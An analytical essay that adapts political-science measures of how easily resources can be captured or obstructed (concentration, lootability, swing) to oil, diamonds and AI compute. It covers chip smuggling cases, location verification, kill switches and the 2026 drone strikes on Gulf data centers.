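Most subnational studies covered a few resources, usually in Africa. Michael Denly, Michael Findley and colleagues built the Global Resources Dataset, which maps the locations of 197 resources in Africa, Asia, the Middle East, Latin America and Europe. Their 2022 paper, *Do Natural Resources Really Cause Civil Conflict?*, used it to test whether areas with more valuable resources had more conflict. These areas did in some versions of the test, but the result depended on the source of price data and the region. The strongest evidence of a positive link came from a method that corrects for the effect of conflict on local prices, and it applied only to Africa. In Latin America, areas with more resource wealth consistently had less conflict.

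Most of the literature on diamonds, gold and coltan covers African cases, so this regional variation matters when applying the criteria elsewhere. Strong police, better jobs or different crops could each explain the Latin American result. Colombia also shows that a regional average can hide a long war with a large income from drugs and oil.

The Rebel Contraband Dataset records what rebels did with resources, which maps of deposits can't show. James Walsh, Justin Conrad and colleagues introduced it in *Funding Rebellion* (2018). For each rebel group and year from 1990 to 2012, the dataset lists which resources the group earned money from and whether it did so by smuggling, extortion, theft or selling future rights. Conrad, Greene and colleagues used such data in their study distinguishing smuggling from extortion. They found that conflicts lasted significantly longer when rebels smuggled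 resources, but not when resources were merely present in the conflict zone.

That finding is hard to reconcile with Lujala's, in which even untouched oil and gas doubled the length of a conflict. The two studies cover different periods and mixtures of resources, and nobody can smuggle oil from a field without wells. Separatists waiting for future oil income and guerrillas selling gems may both fight long wars for unrelated reasons, so the result of a test that pools them will depend on how many of each it contains.

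### How well each criterion has held up

Concentration helps somewhat to predict what kind of war a country will have, but much less to predict whether it will have one. Le Billon's typology links concentrated resources far from the capital with secession, and Ross's results for onshore oil agree. For diffuse resources, Basedau and Wegenast describe a study by Halvard Buhaug and Jan Ketil Rød, who divided Africa into small areas and followed them from 1970 to 2001. Diamonds in an area made non-territorial wars more likely and secession apparently less likely, which also fits the typology. Being near oil had no link to either kind of war, which does not fit. None of these researchers measured a site's perimeter or the number of soldiers needed to hold it. They used the type of resource as a proxy, which also reflects how much capital and labour production takes.

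The tests can't detect capture by rulers who meet no resistance, because their countries count as peaceful. The lower risk of ethnic war among kimberlite producers might therefore reflect either good government or rulers' firm control of the money.

Lootability is a poor predictor of when civil wars start but a better predictor of how long they last. In Fearon's data, wars in which rebels sold contraband lasted 16.6 years on average, against 7.5 years for the others. Some of this gap must come from long wars leading rebels into the trade. Ross found that the Afghan rebels had been fighting for four years before they sold large quantities of contraband, the Angolans for ten, the Cambodians for eleven and the Colombians for almost twenty. The studies of smuggling and of artisanal mineral prices suggest that part of the link is causal, but nobody has a dependable estimate of its size.

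Obstructability has the least direct evidence. None of these studies scored resources by the length of their pipelines or the number of alternative routes. The closest substitute is the contrast between onshore and offshore oil, but that contrast also reflects damage to land and the appeal of secession. The Colombian price study found that violence rose around local government budgets, which armed groups could target without stopping the oil. Case histories show that rebels can fund themselves through holdup for decades, as the ELN did. It is still not known whether countries with exposed pipelines have more or longer wars than countries with protected ones. A researcher could test this by measuring how exposed each country's main export route is and how long it would take to replace.

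## Turning the criteria into measurements

The statistical studies relied on the type of resource. Giving each of the three traits its own number would let a researcher score a particular pipeline, or something no armed group has fought over yet, such as a building full of AI chips.

The method below takes its three criteria from the civil war literature and its two concentration measures from the economics of competition, where regulators use them to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. It also uses value per kilogram, a common proxy for ease of smuggling. The new parts are counting defended sites instead of firms, estimating the share of income a captor could earn without the owner's help, scoring obstruction with three separate numbers, and extending Ross's arithmetic to cases between his two extremes. Nobody has tested the new parts against records of actual conflicts, so for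 now they can organise estimates but can't predict wars.

### Fixing the unit and the captor

The scorer first has to choose a unit, which may be a deposit, a site, an item or a file. "Diamonds" is too broad to score because it covers a kimberlite deposit, the mine that works it and a stone in a courier's pocket, and a lone thief could steal only the stone. Le Billon's two entries for Congolese gold show the confusion that an unclear unit causes.

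The same resource can score low or high on concentration depending on the unit used to measure it. Russia, Botswana and Angola produced about 63 percent of the world's rough diamonds by value in 2025, according to *Russia Still Leads in Rough Diamond Output, But Botswana’s Value Jumps 45%*, a report from the Indian jewellery trade body GJEPC. The industry is therefore concentrated for a foreign government planning sanctions, whose unit is the country, but not for a militia in an Angolan river valley, whose unit is a single digging, because no one digging accounts for much of the output.

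The scorer also has to describe the captor, including its size, skills, expected length of stay, and whether buyers and banks will treat it as the lawful owner. Two hundred guerrillas and a finance ministry will get very different scores for the same mine. Both choices should rest on information available before the fighting, for the reasons that Casamance's marijuana illustrates.

### Measuring concentration

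Suppose a region has several producing sites, and s₁ is the largest site's share of output, s₂ the next largest, and so on. Two measures describe how concentrated production is:

- the top-k share, C = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ
- the Herfindahl index, H = s₁² + s₂² + … over all the sites.

A sensible value for k is the number of sites the captor could hold at once. H ranges from nearly 0, when production is spread over very many small sites, to 1, when it all comes from one site. 1/H is the number of equal-sized sites that would give the same H.

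Two regions can have nearly the same top-three share but very different values of H. If one region has a mine that produces 60 percent of output and forty that produce 1 percent each, its top-three share is 62 percent and its H is 0.36, equivalent to about three equal sites. If a second region has three mines that produce 20 percent each and the same forty small ones, its top-three share is 60 percent and its H is 0.12, equivalent to about eight equal sites. A captor strong enough to hold only one mine would get 60 percent of output in the first region and 20 percent in the second.

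Sites count separately only if someone has to defend them separately. If one garrison protects thirty wells, they are one site. The count also depends on the stage of production. Forty scattered wells may feed a single processing plant, so each well produces 2.5 percent of the output on average, while all of it passes through the plant. A captor who wants to keep producing needs both the wells and the plant, but one who wants to stop production needs only the plant.

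### Price per kilogram

These prices show how much the value of a load can vary:

| Good | Price | Per kilogram | Weight of $1 million worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | $92.94 a barrel (3 December 2026) | $0.68 | 1,470 tonnes |
| Cocaine, wholesale in Spain | about €9,000 a kilogram (November 2026) | roughly $10,000 | about 100 kg |
| Gold | $3,662.83 an ounce (3 December 2026) | $117,800 | 8.5 kg |
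| Rough diamonds | $93.43 a carat (2025 average) | $467,000 | 2.1 kg |

The oil price is for Brent, the global benchmark, from The Business Times' *Oil settles US$2 per barrel lower as market weighs mounting supply* (2026), and the gold price is from WAM's *Gold prices steady on Thursday* (2026). A barrel of crude weighs about 136 kilograms. Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026) gives a 52-week range of $58.92 to $118.35 a barrel, so even at the top of that range a kilogram sold for only 87 cents.

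Cocaine has no public price, and estimates vary widely. The figure in the table comes from Crimesite's *Cocaïneprijs in Spanje in tien jaar tijd met 70 procent gedaald* (2026), a Dutch report of what unnamed sources told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE. The same sources put the price ten years earlier at nearly €30,000. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026) gives €12,000 to €14,000, citing police and court sources around Barcelona. Xataka's *La cocaína es hoy un 18% más barata* (2026) gives the EU drugs agency's range for 2024 as €25,000 to €42,200. The highest of these figures is nearly five times the lowest, partly because they cover different years and places. Any of them would leave cocaine well below gold and more than ten thousand times as valuable as crude by weight, so cocaine's rank is much more certain than its price. A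 rebel group in Colombia would receive the local price, which is far below the price in Spain.

Diamonds vary even more, since stones differ in size and quality. Gem-quality rough has no internationally set price, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Diamond facts*, which puts the dust and powder that make up most of Canada's imports by quantity at roughly $1 a carat on average. That is about $5,000 a kilogram, less than cocaine. Russian stones averaged $86 a carat in 2025, according to Rapaport's *Russia Largest Rough Producer by Value in 2025 for Third Year* (2026), and Angolan stones about $97 in trade figures from the Kimberley Process (2026). In 2023, the average was $323 in Liberia and $517 in Namibia, which ranked first, according to Statista's *Average value per carat of diamonds produced worldwide in 2023, by country* (2024).

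Price per kilogram can't measure lootability on its own. Namibia's diamonds would look like the best loot in the world by that measure, but ships gather many of them from the seabed with equipment that no guerrilla band could run.

Data has no weight, so the measure is the time a thief needs to copy the file. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, and about nine days at ten megabits per second. The file's price does not affect that time, whereas a thief of physical goods carries more value per trip when the goods are expensive.

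### The share a captor can earn

The other measure of lootability is λ (lambda), the share of a resource's former income that the captor could earn with its own staff and suppliers. A good starting point is Graham's (2011) master's thesis at Emory University, *Decisive Victories or Negotiated Settlements*, which sorted resources into four grades of lootability based on the inputs that extraction needs, the transport, and the markets where rebels could sell. Alluvial gems were "highly lootable", drugs and timber "lootable", kimberlite diamonds and mined metals "nonlootable", and oil and gas "highly nonlootable".

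A rough calculation can estimate how much a captor would earn, which a grade can't. If a group can extract 80 percent of the former output, get half of that to a buyer and sell it at 60 percent of the market price, then λ is about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.24, leaving costs aside. Multiplying is better than adding because a captor that lacks any one of these abilities earns nothing, as when a militia has excellent smugglers and willing dealers but can't mine a kimberlite pipe.

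λ for oil isn't always zero. Graham notes that Libyan rebels sold crude to Qatar in May 2011 from fields near Tobruk, until attacks by Muammar Gaddafi's forces halted production. In the Niger Delta, armed groups drew oil straight from the pipelines, a practice known as bunkering. The Libyans had a friendly government as a buyer, and the Nigerians needed no wells of their own. Neither advantage comes from the oil itself.

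λ can also change when a war ends. Graham argues that a government can let former rebels keep a legal gem business as part of a peace settlement, but it can't sign an agreement that lets them go on selling drugs. In her model the rebels keep the peace only if their illegal income is below a certain threshold, which rises as war becomes more costly. A scorer who wants to know whether a settlement will last therefore needs one λ for wartime and another for the peace.

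### Measuring obstruction

Ross's definition of obstructability fixes the force at a few lightly armed people. A more detailed measure records the share of output that an attack stops, the time it takes to restore that output, and the force the attack needs.

Events in 2026 show how much a resource's obstructability depends on alternative routes. Iran attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, several tankers hit naval mines, and the United States blockaded ships loading at Iranian ports. Even so, The Business Times reported that oil flows from the Gulf in November were above 80 percent of their pre-war level. Saudi Arabia's main way around the strait is a pipeline to the Red Sea, which CNA's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026) described as at growing risk of attack. Russian petrol production fell 24 percent between October and November as Ukrainian drones forced refineries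 to halt. That figure leaves out any output Russia had already lost by October, so the baseline should be a month from before the attacks began.

The share of output stopped also differs from the share of income lost. In late November Brent was 52 percent more expensive than a year earlier. A producer that exported 80 percent of its earlier volume at that price would earn about 22 percent more than before, ignoring extra shipping and insurance costs. A small producer bears the whole loss when its exports are blocked, because the world price doesn't change.

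The force needed to obstruct a resource ranges from one person with explosives to a navy. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed attacks on the port of Jeddah and on two Saudi gas facilities, so an armed group that isn't a recognised government can sometimes reach targets that Ross would have thought safe from rebels. A scorer should record the weapons needed as well as the number of people.

Smugglers face the opposite problem, and high value by weight helps them. Berliner Zeitung's *Kokain-Schmuggel* describes speedboats that carry up to four tonnes of cocaine at more than 110 kilometres an hour. Police and customs in southern Spain reportedly have fewer than ten boats that can keep up with the fastest of them. At €9,000 a kilogram, four tonnes of cocaine is worth €36 million, enough to replace many lost boats. Four tonnes of crude oil is 29 barrels, worth about $2,700.

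### Swing

Ross's arithmetic gave a shift of R for an unlootable resource and 2R for a lootable one. Most real cases fall somewhere else, which two shares can express:

swing = (δ + λ)R

R is the yearly income the resource produced before anyone captured it, δ (delta) is the share of R the owner loses, and λ (lambda) is the share the captor gains. Ross's unlootable resources have δ = 1 and λ = 0, and his lootable ones have δ = 1 and λ = 1. Sierra Leone's heavily smuggled diamonds had δ near 0 in 1991. Copying a file may also leave its owner's income unchanged at first.

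Holdup payments need a separate entry because the captor doesn't run the resource, and the earlier pipeline example shows how to count them.

### An oil field and a diamond field

Take an onshore oil field ten kilometres square that produces 100,000 barrels a day. All the crude passes through one processing plant and one pipeline. At $92.94 a barrel, with costs of $25 a barrel, the rent is about $2.48 billion a year, and the state collects all of it.

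The diamond field is a river valley of 400 square kilometres where 20,000 people dig at 200 places of equal size. They find 400,000 carats a year, which weigh 80 kilograms. Ross's data listed only alluvial stones for Liberia, so its price is a better guide for this field than the world average. At $323 a carat, the stones sell for $129 million. If the diggers need $30 million for food and tools, the rent is $99 million. The government taxes half the stones at 5 percent and collects about $3 million.

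The captor is a rebel army of 2,000 fighters with no oil engineers. At the guard density used in the earlier examples, surrounding the oil field takes 1,000 fighters and surrounding the valley takes 2,000, so the rebels can hold either one.

Suppose the oil rises under its own pressure, and the rebels fill twenty tankers a day with 220 barrels each and sell it at half price. They earn about $204,000 a day, or $75 million a year, before paying for trucks and drivers. That gives a λ of 0.03. Islamic State ran a similar trade in Syria in 2014 and 2015.

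Suppose the diggers in the valley hide 40 percent of the stones, worth more than their food and tools cost. The rebels take the rest and sell them for $58 million, three-quarters of the market price, so λ is 0.59.

| | Oil field | Alluvial diamond field |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the five largest sites | 100% | 2.5% |
| Herfindahl index | 1 | 0.005 |
| Price per kilogram | $0.68 | $1.6 million |
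| λ for the rebels | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Output stopped by one small attack | 100% | Almost none |
| Time to restore it | About three days | None needed |
| Force needed to stop all output | A few people with explosives | About 2,000 soldiers |
| δ for the government | 1 | 0.03 |
| Swing if the rebels hold it | $2.55 billion | $61 million |

λ is a share, so it can hide how much money is at stake. The rebels would earn somewhat more from the unlootable oil than from the lootable diamonds, because the oil field is so much bigger. The trucks would be easy for an air force to find, though, and a year's output of diamonds would fit in a few rucksacks. The government's losses differ far more, at $2.48 billion against $3 million. Ross's rule would have given the diamond field a swing of $198 million, more than three times the estimate here.

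These figures vary a lot with price. The oil field's rent would have been $1.24 billion at the past year's lowest Brent price and $3.41 billion at the highest. Doubling the price nearly tripled the rent because the cost of pumping stayed the same.

If the captor is a sitting government, the ranking by λ reverses. If private owners were earning the oil rent, the government could order the company to hand it over, and λ would be close to 1 as long as the engineers stayed at work. In the valley, the government would have to collect from 20,000 diggers who can hide a stone in a shoe, and it might do little better than the 0.03 it already gets.

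### Why the scores should not be added

A single capturability index would be convenient, but it would hide the difference between resources that are easy to loot and those that are easy to obstruct. Suppose a scorer rates the oil field 1 out of 10 for lootability and 9 for obstructability, and the diamond field 9 and 1. Both fields total 10, although rebels would sell the diamonds from one and bomb the pipeline from the other.

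Much of this comes from value-to-weight, which enters both the lootability and obstructability scores. A high price per kilogram makes a good easy to carry off and lets smugglers send many small loads by different routes, which makes the flow hard to block. Adding the two scores counts the same trait twice with opposite signs, so much of the information cancels out.

Captors also weigh the criteria differently. A smuggler cares mainly about λ, while a saboteur cares mainly about the pipeline. A finance minister wants a concentrated resource that is hard to loot, because fewer people can evade the tax. No fixed weights suit all of them. A scorer who needs one number can estimate a particular captor's yearly gain in dollars and subtract the cost of the force, as long as they report which captor the result applies to.

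### Four properties for governing compute

Researchers on AI policy have made a similar list for a different purpose. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to know which ingredient of AI a government could regulate most easily. They compared computing power ("compute") with data, algorithms, skilled people and finished models on four properties:

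| Property | Compute | Trained model | Closest measure above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability: can a regulator find it? | High | Low | None |
| Excludability: can someone keep others from using it? | High | Medium | λ |
| Quantifiability: can a regulator count it? | High | Low | R |
| Supply chain concentration: do a few firms supply it? | High | High | Top-k share |

Compute was the only one of the five to score high on every criterion. Big data centers use so much power and land that most are easy to spot, though an owner might hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Whoever has the chips can cut off a user by disconnecting the network or the electricity. Hackers may get in, but the operator can remove them once it notices them. While one person is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it, whereas any number of people can use a copied algorithm. Chips are also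 easy to count, and at the time one company, TSMC in Taiwan, made the large majority of the most advanced ones.

The civil war criteria have no equivalent of detectability, but the contrast between easily taxed coltan and easily hidden gold in eastern Congo suggests they should.

Sastry and colleagues score the properties for a lawful regulator, but the same properties would help a ruler who wanted the income or the computing for himself. A government that can find every large cluster, count its chips and cut off dangerous users can also cut off its opponents. Their high rating of compute as a thing to govern therefore also implies that a state could capture it easily. However, a government can use supply chain concentration only if the few suppliers are in its own territory or an ally's.

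### Found and built resources

These calculations are all based on wealth that was already in the ground. The essay *Compute Curse* compares computing power to oil, but it also raises the objection that compute, unlike oil, comes from deliberate research and investment rather than discovery. If someone seizes a cluster, investors may never build the next one.

Suppose a cluster costs $3 billion and earns $1 billion a year above its running costs for five years. The whole $5 billion is rent as defined at the start, but investors need $3 billion of it back before they will build another cluster, even ignoring interest. Economists call that $3 billion a quasi-rent. A captor can take it once, but then investors stop building clusters.

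A government that seizes the cluster and runs it perfectly gets $5 billion, while one that takes half of the $2 billion surplus in tax gets $1 billion per cluster. If companies build one new cluster every five years, total tax revenue takes 25 years to reach $5 billion. If they double the number built every five years, the government collects $1 billion, then $2 billion, then $4 billion, and the total passes $5 billion within fifteen years. If the government would run the seized cluster badly, with a λ of 0.4, tax revenue exceeds the value of seizure within ten years.

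The objection therefore applies strongly to a government that expects to be in power for a long time and wants an AI industry, less to coup leaders who may be gone next year, and least to a foreign state that mainly wants its rival to have less computing power. That state gains from δ even if λ is zero, and it gains more if the attack also scares investors away from the rival.

*Compute Curse* argues that the steady growth of computing power was nearly unavoidable for any civilisation like ours, and so still resembles a natural endowment. That may be true of the world as a whole, but it doesn't help a particular government, because investors can respond to a seizure by building in another country.

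Oil also needs investment in exploration, drilling and pipelines, and companies avoid countries that have seized other companies' wells. But unlike a cluster, which doesn't exist until someone builds it, oil that nobody drills for is still there for the next investor.

Governments have often treated built capacity as a strategic prize anyway. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares compute to steel production capacity as well as to oil. Steel capacity can be hard to exploit after capture. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel, to collect unpaid war reparations. German workers refused to cooperate, and for months the occupiers got far less coal than they had expected, until the German government ended the resistance that September. The mines and mills stayed intact, so λ depended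 almost entirely on whether the workforce would work for the occupiers.

One year's swing isn't enough for a built asset, so the scorer should estimate λ for the first year and again for the year when the equipment needs replacing. The scorer should also list separately the planned projects that investors would cancel, which are a loss to the owner but bring the captor nothing.

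## Compute clusters

The owner of a cluster has a campus (its buildings and power supply), the servers inside it, and the computing time rented to customers. An army could occupy the campus, a dishonest buyer could resell servers, and a hacker with a stolen password could use the computing time remotely. These three assets score so differently that a single score for "compute" would mean little.

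### Sites, countries and companies

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, generally counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are less than about ten kilometres apart. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest site in November as the campus that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 in Memphis is second with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, is third with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three is uncertain.

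Together the three sites have 2,807 MW. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* put all the AI chips sold through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, and newer chips do more work per watt, so 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent is a reasonable guess at the average. The world total is then about 20,200 MW, and the three sites' share is 14 percent. Averages of 1.3 and 0.7 kilowatts would give 11 and 20 percent. Companies have installed many more chips during 2026, so the true share is probably towards the lower end.

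Computing power is far more concentrated by country than by site. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts the United States at about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025, China at 14 percent and the European Union at less than 5 percent. The top two countries hold 89 percent, and the Herfindahl index is about 0.58, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares. All the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than New Carlisle.

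IAPS gives nearly the same national shares, but perhaps only because both used the same data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives similar figures for early 2025, based on a list of about 500 machines that covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their machines, especially any that contain smuggled chips, so China's share could be higher than these figures suggest.

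Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. All five companies are headquartered in the United States, so the US government could reach most of the world's AI computing through them.

However, most companies that develop the most advanced models rent the chips they use instead of owning them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Colossus 1, the predecessor of the Memphis site, belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. A captor who wanted Anthropic's computing capacity would have to deal with several owners.

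### Running a captured campus

A campus can earn as much as an oil field. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity, or about $2.4 billion a year. In the United States, electricity costs less than 10 percent of that. If power, staff and repairs together took 20 percent, the rent would be $1.9 billion a year, about three-quarters of the rent from the 100,000-barrel-a-day oil field in the earlier example.

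Much of that is a quasi-rent, which investors need to recover before they will build again. Owners replace chips and servers every three to six years, and one investment firm cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues puts annual depreciation at about seven times the electricity bill. That is $0.8 billion a year if electricity takes 5 percent of revenue, or $1.7 billion if it takes 10 percent. At the higher figure, a government could tax hardly anything without driving investors away.

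At the guard density used earlier, a militia could surround a campus two kilometres square with 200 soldiers. To earn income from it, the militia would need a power station's worth of electricity, engineers to keep the machines running, and customers willing to send their data to a building it controls. Customers can leave much faster than a mine's workers can, because they only have to move their software to another provider. So λ, the share of the income that the captor could earn, is close to zero for a militia even if nobody damages anything.

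The host government starts from a better position. It can already tax the operator, require it to take local partners and make it keep certain data in the country. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), officials can also direct state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. If a host government seized a campus, lost 20 percent of output because suppliers withdrew their technicians, and lost half the remaining business because foreign customers left, λ would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, in the first year.

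λ would fall steeply once the chips needed replacing, because the replacements come from abroad. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) describes a US rule, published in July, that lets the UAE's main AI computing companies, G42 and Core42, buy advanced American chips without an export licence until 6 April 2027. By then they must either become US companies, a term the rule does not define, or apply to the Commerce Department. Switching to AMD or Qualcomm would not help, because their chips need the same approval. If a government that had seized a campus could replace only a tenth of its chips, λ would fall from 0.4 to 0.04.

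The US government faces no such limit. It has legal authority over the owners of most of the world's clusters and over chip exports, and the engineers work for US companies. λ for the US government could be close to 1 if the staff cooperated and the courts allowed the seizure. Chip suppliers' dependence on a few factories abroad is a separate weakness.

### Smuggled servers

A server is much easier to carry off than a campus. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers at a total of $170 million, or about $227,000 each. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so at that price it would be worth about $1,700 a kilogram. Its Blackwell successor weighs about 142 kilograms and, at an assumed price of $450,000, would be worth about $3,200 a kilogram.

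Either server would be thousands of times more valuable by weight than crude oil, but less valuable than wholesale cocaine in Spain. The H100 plug-in card, which holds a single chip, weighs about 1.2 kilograms, so one that sold for $25,000 would be worth roughly $21,000 a kilogram, twice as much as the cocaine.

The largest known diversion case involved whole servers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to a server manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 while pretending the servers were for its own use. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth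 went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At the two prices above, that would be 1,100 to 2,250 servers, weighing 160 to 290 tonnes. An FBI official mentioned only "hundreds" of servers, so each may have cost more and the total weight may have been lower.

In this case, prosecutors allege fraud by buyers and insiders, not the use of force. When the manufacturer's auditors came to check the stock, the defendants allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras filmed one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas.

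These remain allegations, apart from what one defendant has admitted. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate export controls and to three other counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*, a Taiwanese report, gives his sentencing date as 8 September 2027 and says that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies guilt and that Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager, has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior managers did not know of the scheme.

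The swing formula oddly puts δ at about zero here, because the Southeast Asian company paid for the servers and the owner lost no income. But the United States lost control over who uses the chips. The Chinese buyers gained computing power, and the brokers presumably gained a markup that exists only because the sale was illegal. A marketing executive in another case allegedly wrote of millions of dollars in profit per order. Greg Thomas, whose firm monitors the grey market in chips, told Gerut that "the money is just too good" and that export controls had created an artificial scarcity.

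Export controls make a chip contraband depending on where it goes, much as the Kimberley Process makes a diamond contraband if it lacks a certificate. Ross expected contraband to favour rebels over governments, but here the seller's country imposes the ban, so a buyer in China can use the chips openly and may have the local government's approval.

A chip's status can also change quickly. The indictment lists Nvidia's H200 among the controlled models, but by March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive had said the company had restarted H200 production for customers in China. This weakened the reason to smuggle the H200, even though the servers were as portable as before.

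Smuggling doesn't always succeed. The 750-server order fell through because of one company's compliance checks, and the same group's next attempt, for 500 servers, also fell through. Prosecutors in a Florida case say that 400 older Nvidia chips reached China through a fake property company, but that police stopped two later shipments. Court cases can't show how many other attempts succeeded unnoticed.

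### Checking and disabling chips

Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems, which makes them harder, but not impossible, to keep running. Two technical measures would go further.

A location check uses a message's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted computer sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a computer in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne describe this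 method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024).

A replica server with a genuine sticker could not respond to a location check. The seller would know within days that thousands of chips had stopped responding, and could refuse the next order. The servers already in China would still work, though, so location checks alone would lower λ only for future shipments. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a form of location check for controlled chips.

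Remote disabling would also affect chips that smugglers had already delivered. Suppose a diverted server would work for five years, and the lack of support reduces its value to the buyer by 10 percent, so that λ is 0.9. If the manufacturer could shut down nine in ten diverted servers after one year, those servers would work for only a fifth of that time. λ would fall to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. This ignores that a new chip earns more than an old one. Buyers would pay less for smuggled servers, and some smugglers would no longer find the trade worth the risk of prison.

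Nvidia opposes kill switches built into chips. It argued in 2025 that hackers and hostile governments could learn to use them, which would make every chip less safe. China's internet regulator had already summoned the company that summer over suspected hidden controls in chips sold there, and Nvidia denied that they existed.

The ability to disable chips also gives the manufacturer, or the government that regulates it, leverage over lawful owners. A country that had paid for 100,000 chips would lose the use of them if Washington ordered the manufacturer to switch them off during a trade dispute, and Washington would need no weapons to do this. An Oracle executive quoted in EnterpriseAM's *UAE SMEs are borrowing again, but the conflict’s squeeze isn’t over* said that clients in the Gulf wanted to know who has access to "the big kill switch". A measure that lowers λ for smugglers may therefore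 raise the supplier state's ability to obstruct everyone else.

### Rented and stolen computing time

Computing time has no weight and, unlike oil, can't be stored. If a chip stands idle for an hour, the owner loses that hour's income for good.

One person can steal computing time with a stolen account. A thief who ran 1,000 chips for 30 days at $3 per chip-hour would use about $2.2 million worth. But the thief has to keep using the owner's machines, so λ can be high for a few days and then fall to zero when the owner closes the account. The owner loses more when the cluster is busy, because using idle chips costs little beyond electricity, while using fully booked ones displaces paying customers.

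A buyer can rent computing power without moving a chip across a border. Under US rules in 2025, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced server could often rent the same server in a data center in Southeast Asia. A location check would not detect this, since the chip would be where it should be. But the provider can cut off a renter's access at any time, whereas the owner of a smuggled server can keep running it until it breaks or the manufacturer disables it.

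A government can take computing time without seizing a campus. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill certain government orders before others. If the government used it to put its own work first on rented chips, other customers would wait or go elsewhere. The government would get the computing time, and the companies would still run the machines and pay the staff.

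### The strikes in the Gulf

In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn 2026) reports that these are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers. Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain site was targeted for its possible role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on this, and nobody has shown publicly that the strikes affected American military computing.

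AWS groups its data centers into regions, and each region into at least three zones, so that if one zone fails the others can take over. The computing professor Mike Chapple said that losing a single data center would normally matter little (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*, Associated Press). But according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, and plans that relied on a neighbouring zone failed.

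AWS's facilities took far longer to repair than a pipeline does. At the end of April AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected recovery to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In Bahrain, further drone activity disrupted the region in late March, and the loss of a second zone in April took it offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that on 15 September AWS gave up on restoring data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the outage there will probably last at least nine months.

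Customers recovered much sooner if they could move to another region. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* reports that the ride and delivery company Careem did so overnight and reported full service the next day. AWS said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. This suggests that AWS kept earning from many of them elsewhere, so its δ was well below 1 even where its buildings stopped working. Customers whose only copy of their data was in a lost zone could not move this way.

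The strikes therefore give two different scores for obstructability. The Bahrain region lost 100 percent of its output, with a restoration time of at least nine months, while the computing services that customers bought were often interrupted for only a day or so. The strikes used a state's drones, a much greater force than the few lightly armed people Ross describes. Iran gained no computing from the strikes, so λ was zero.

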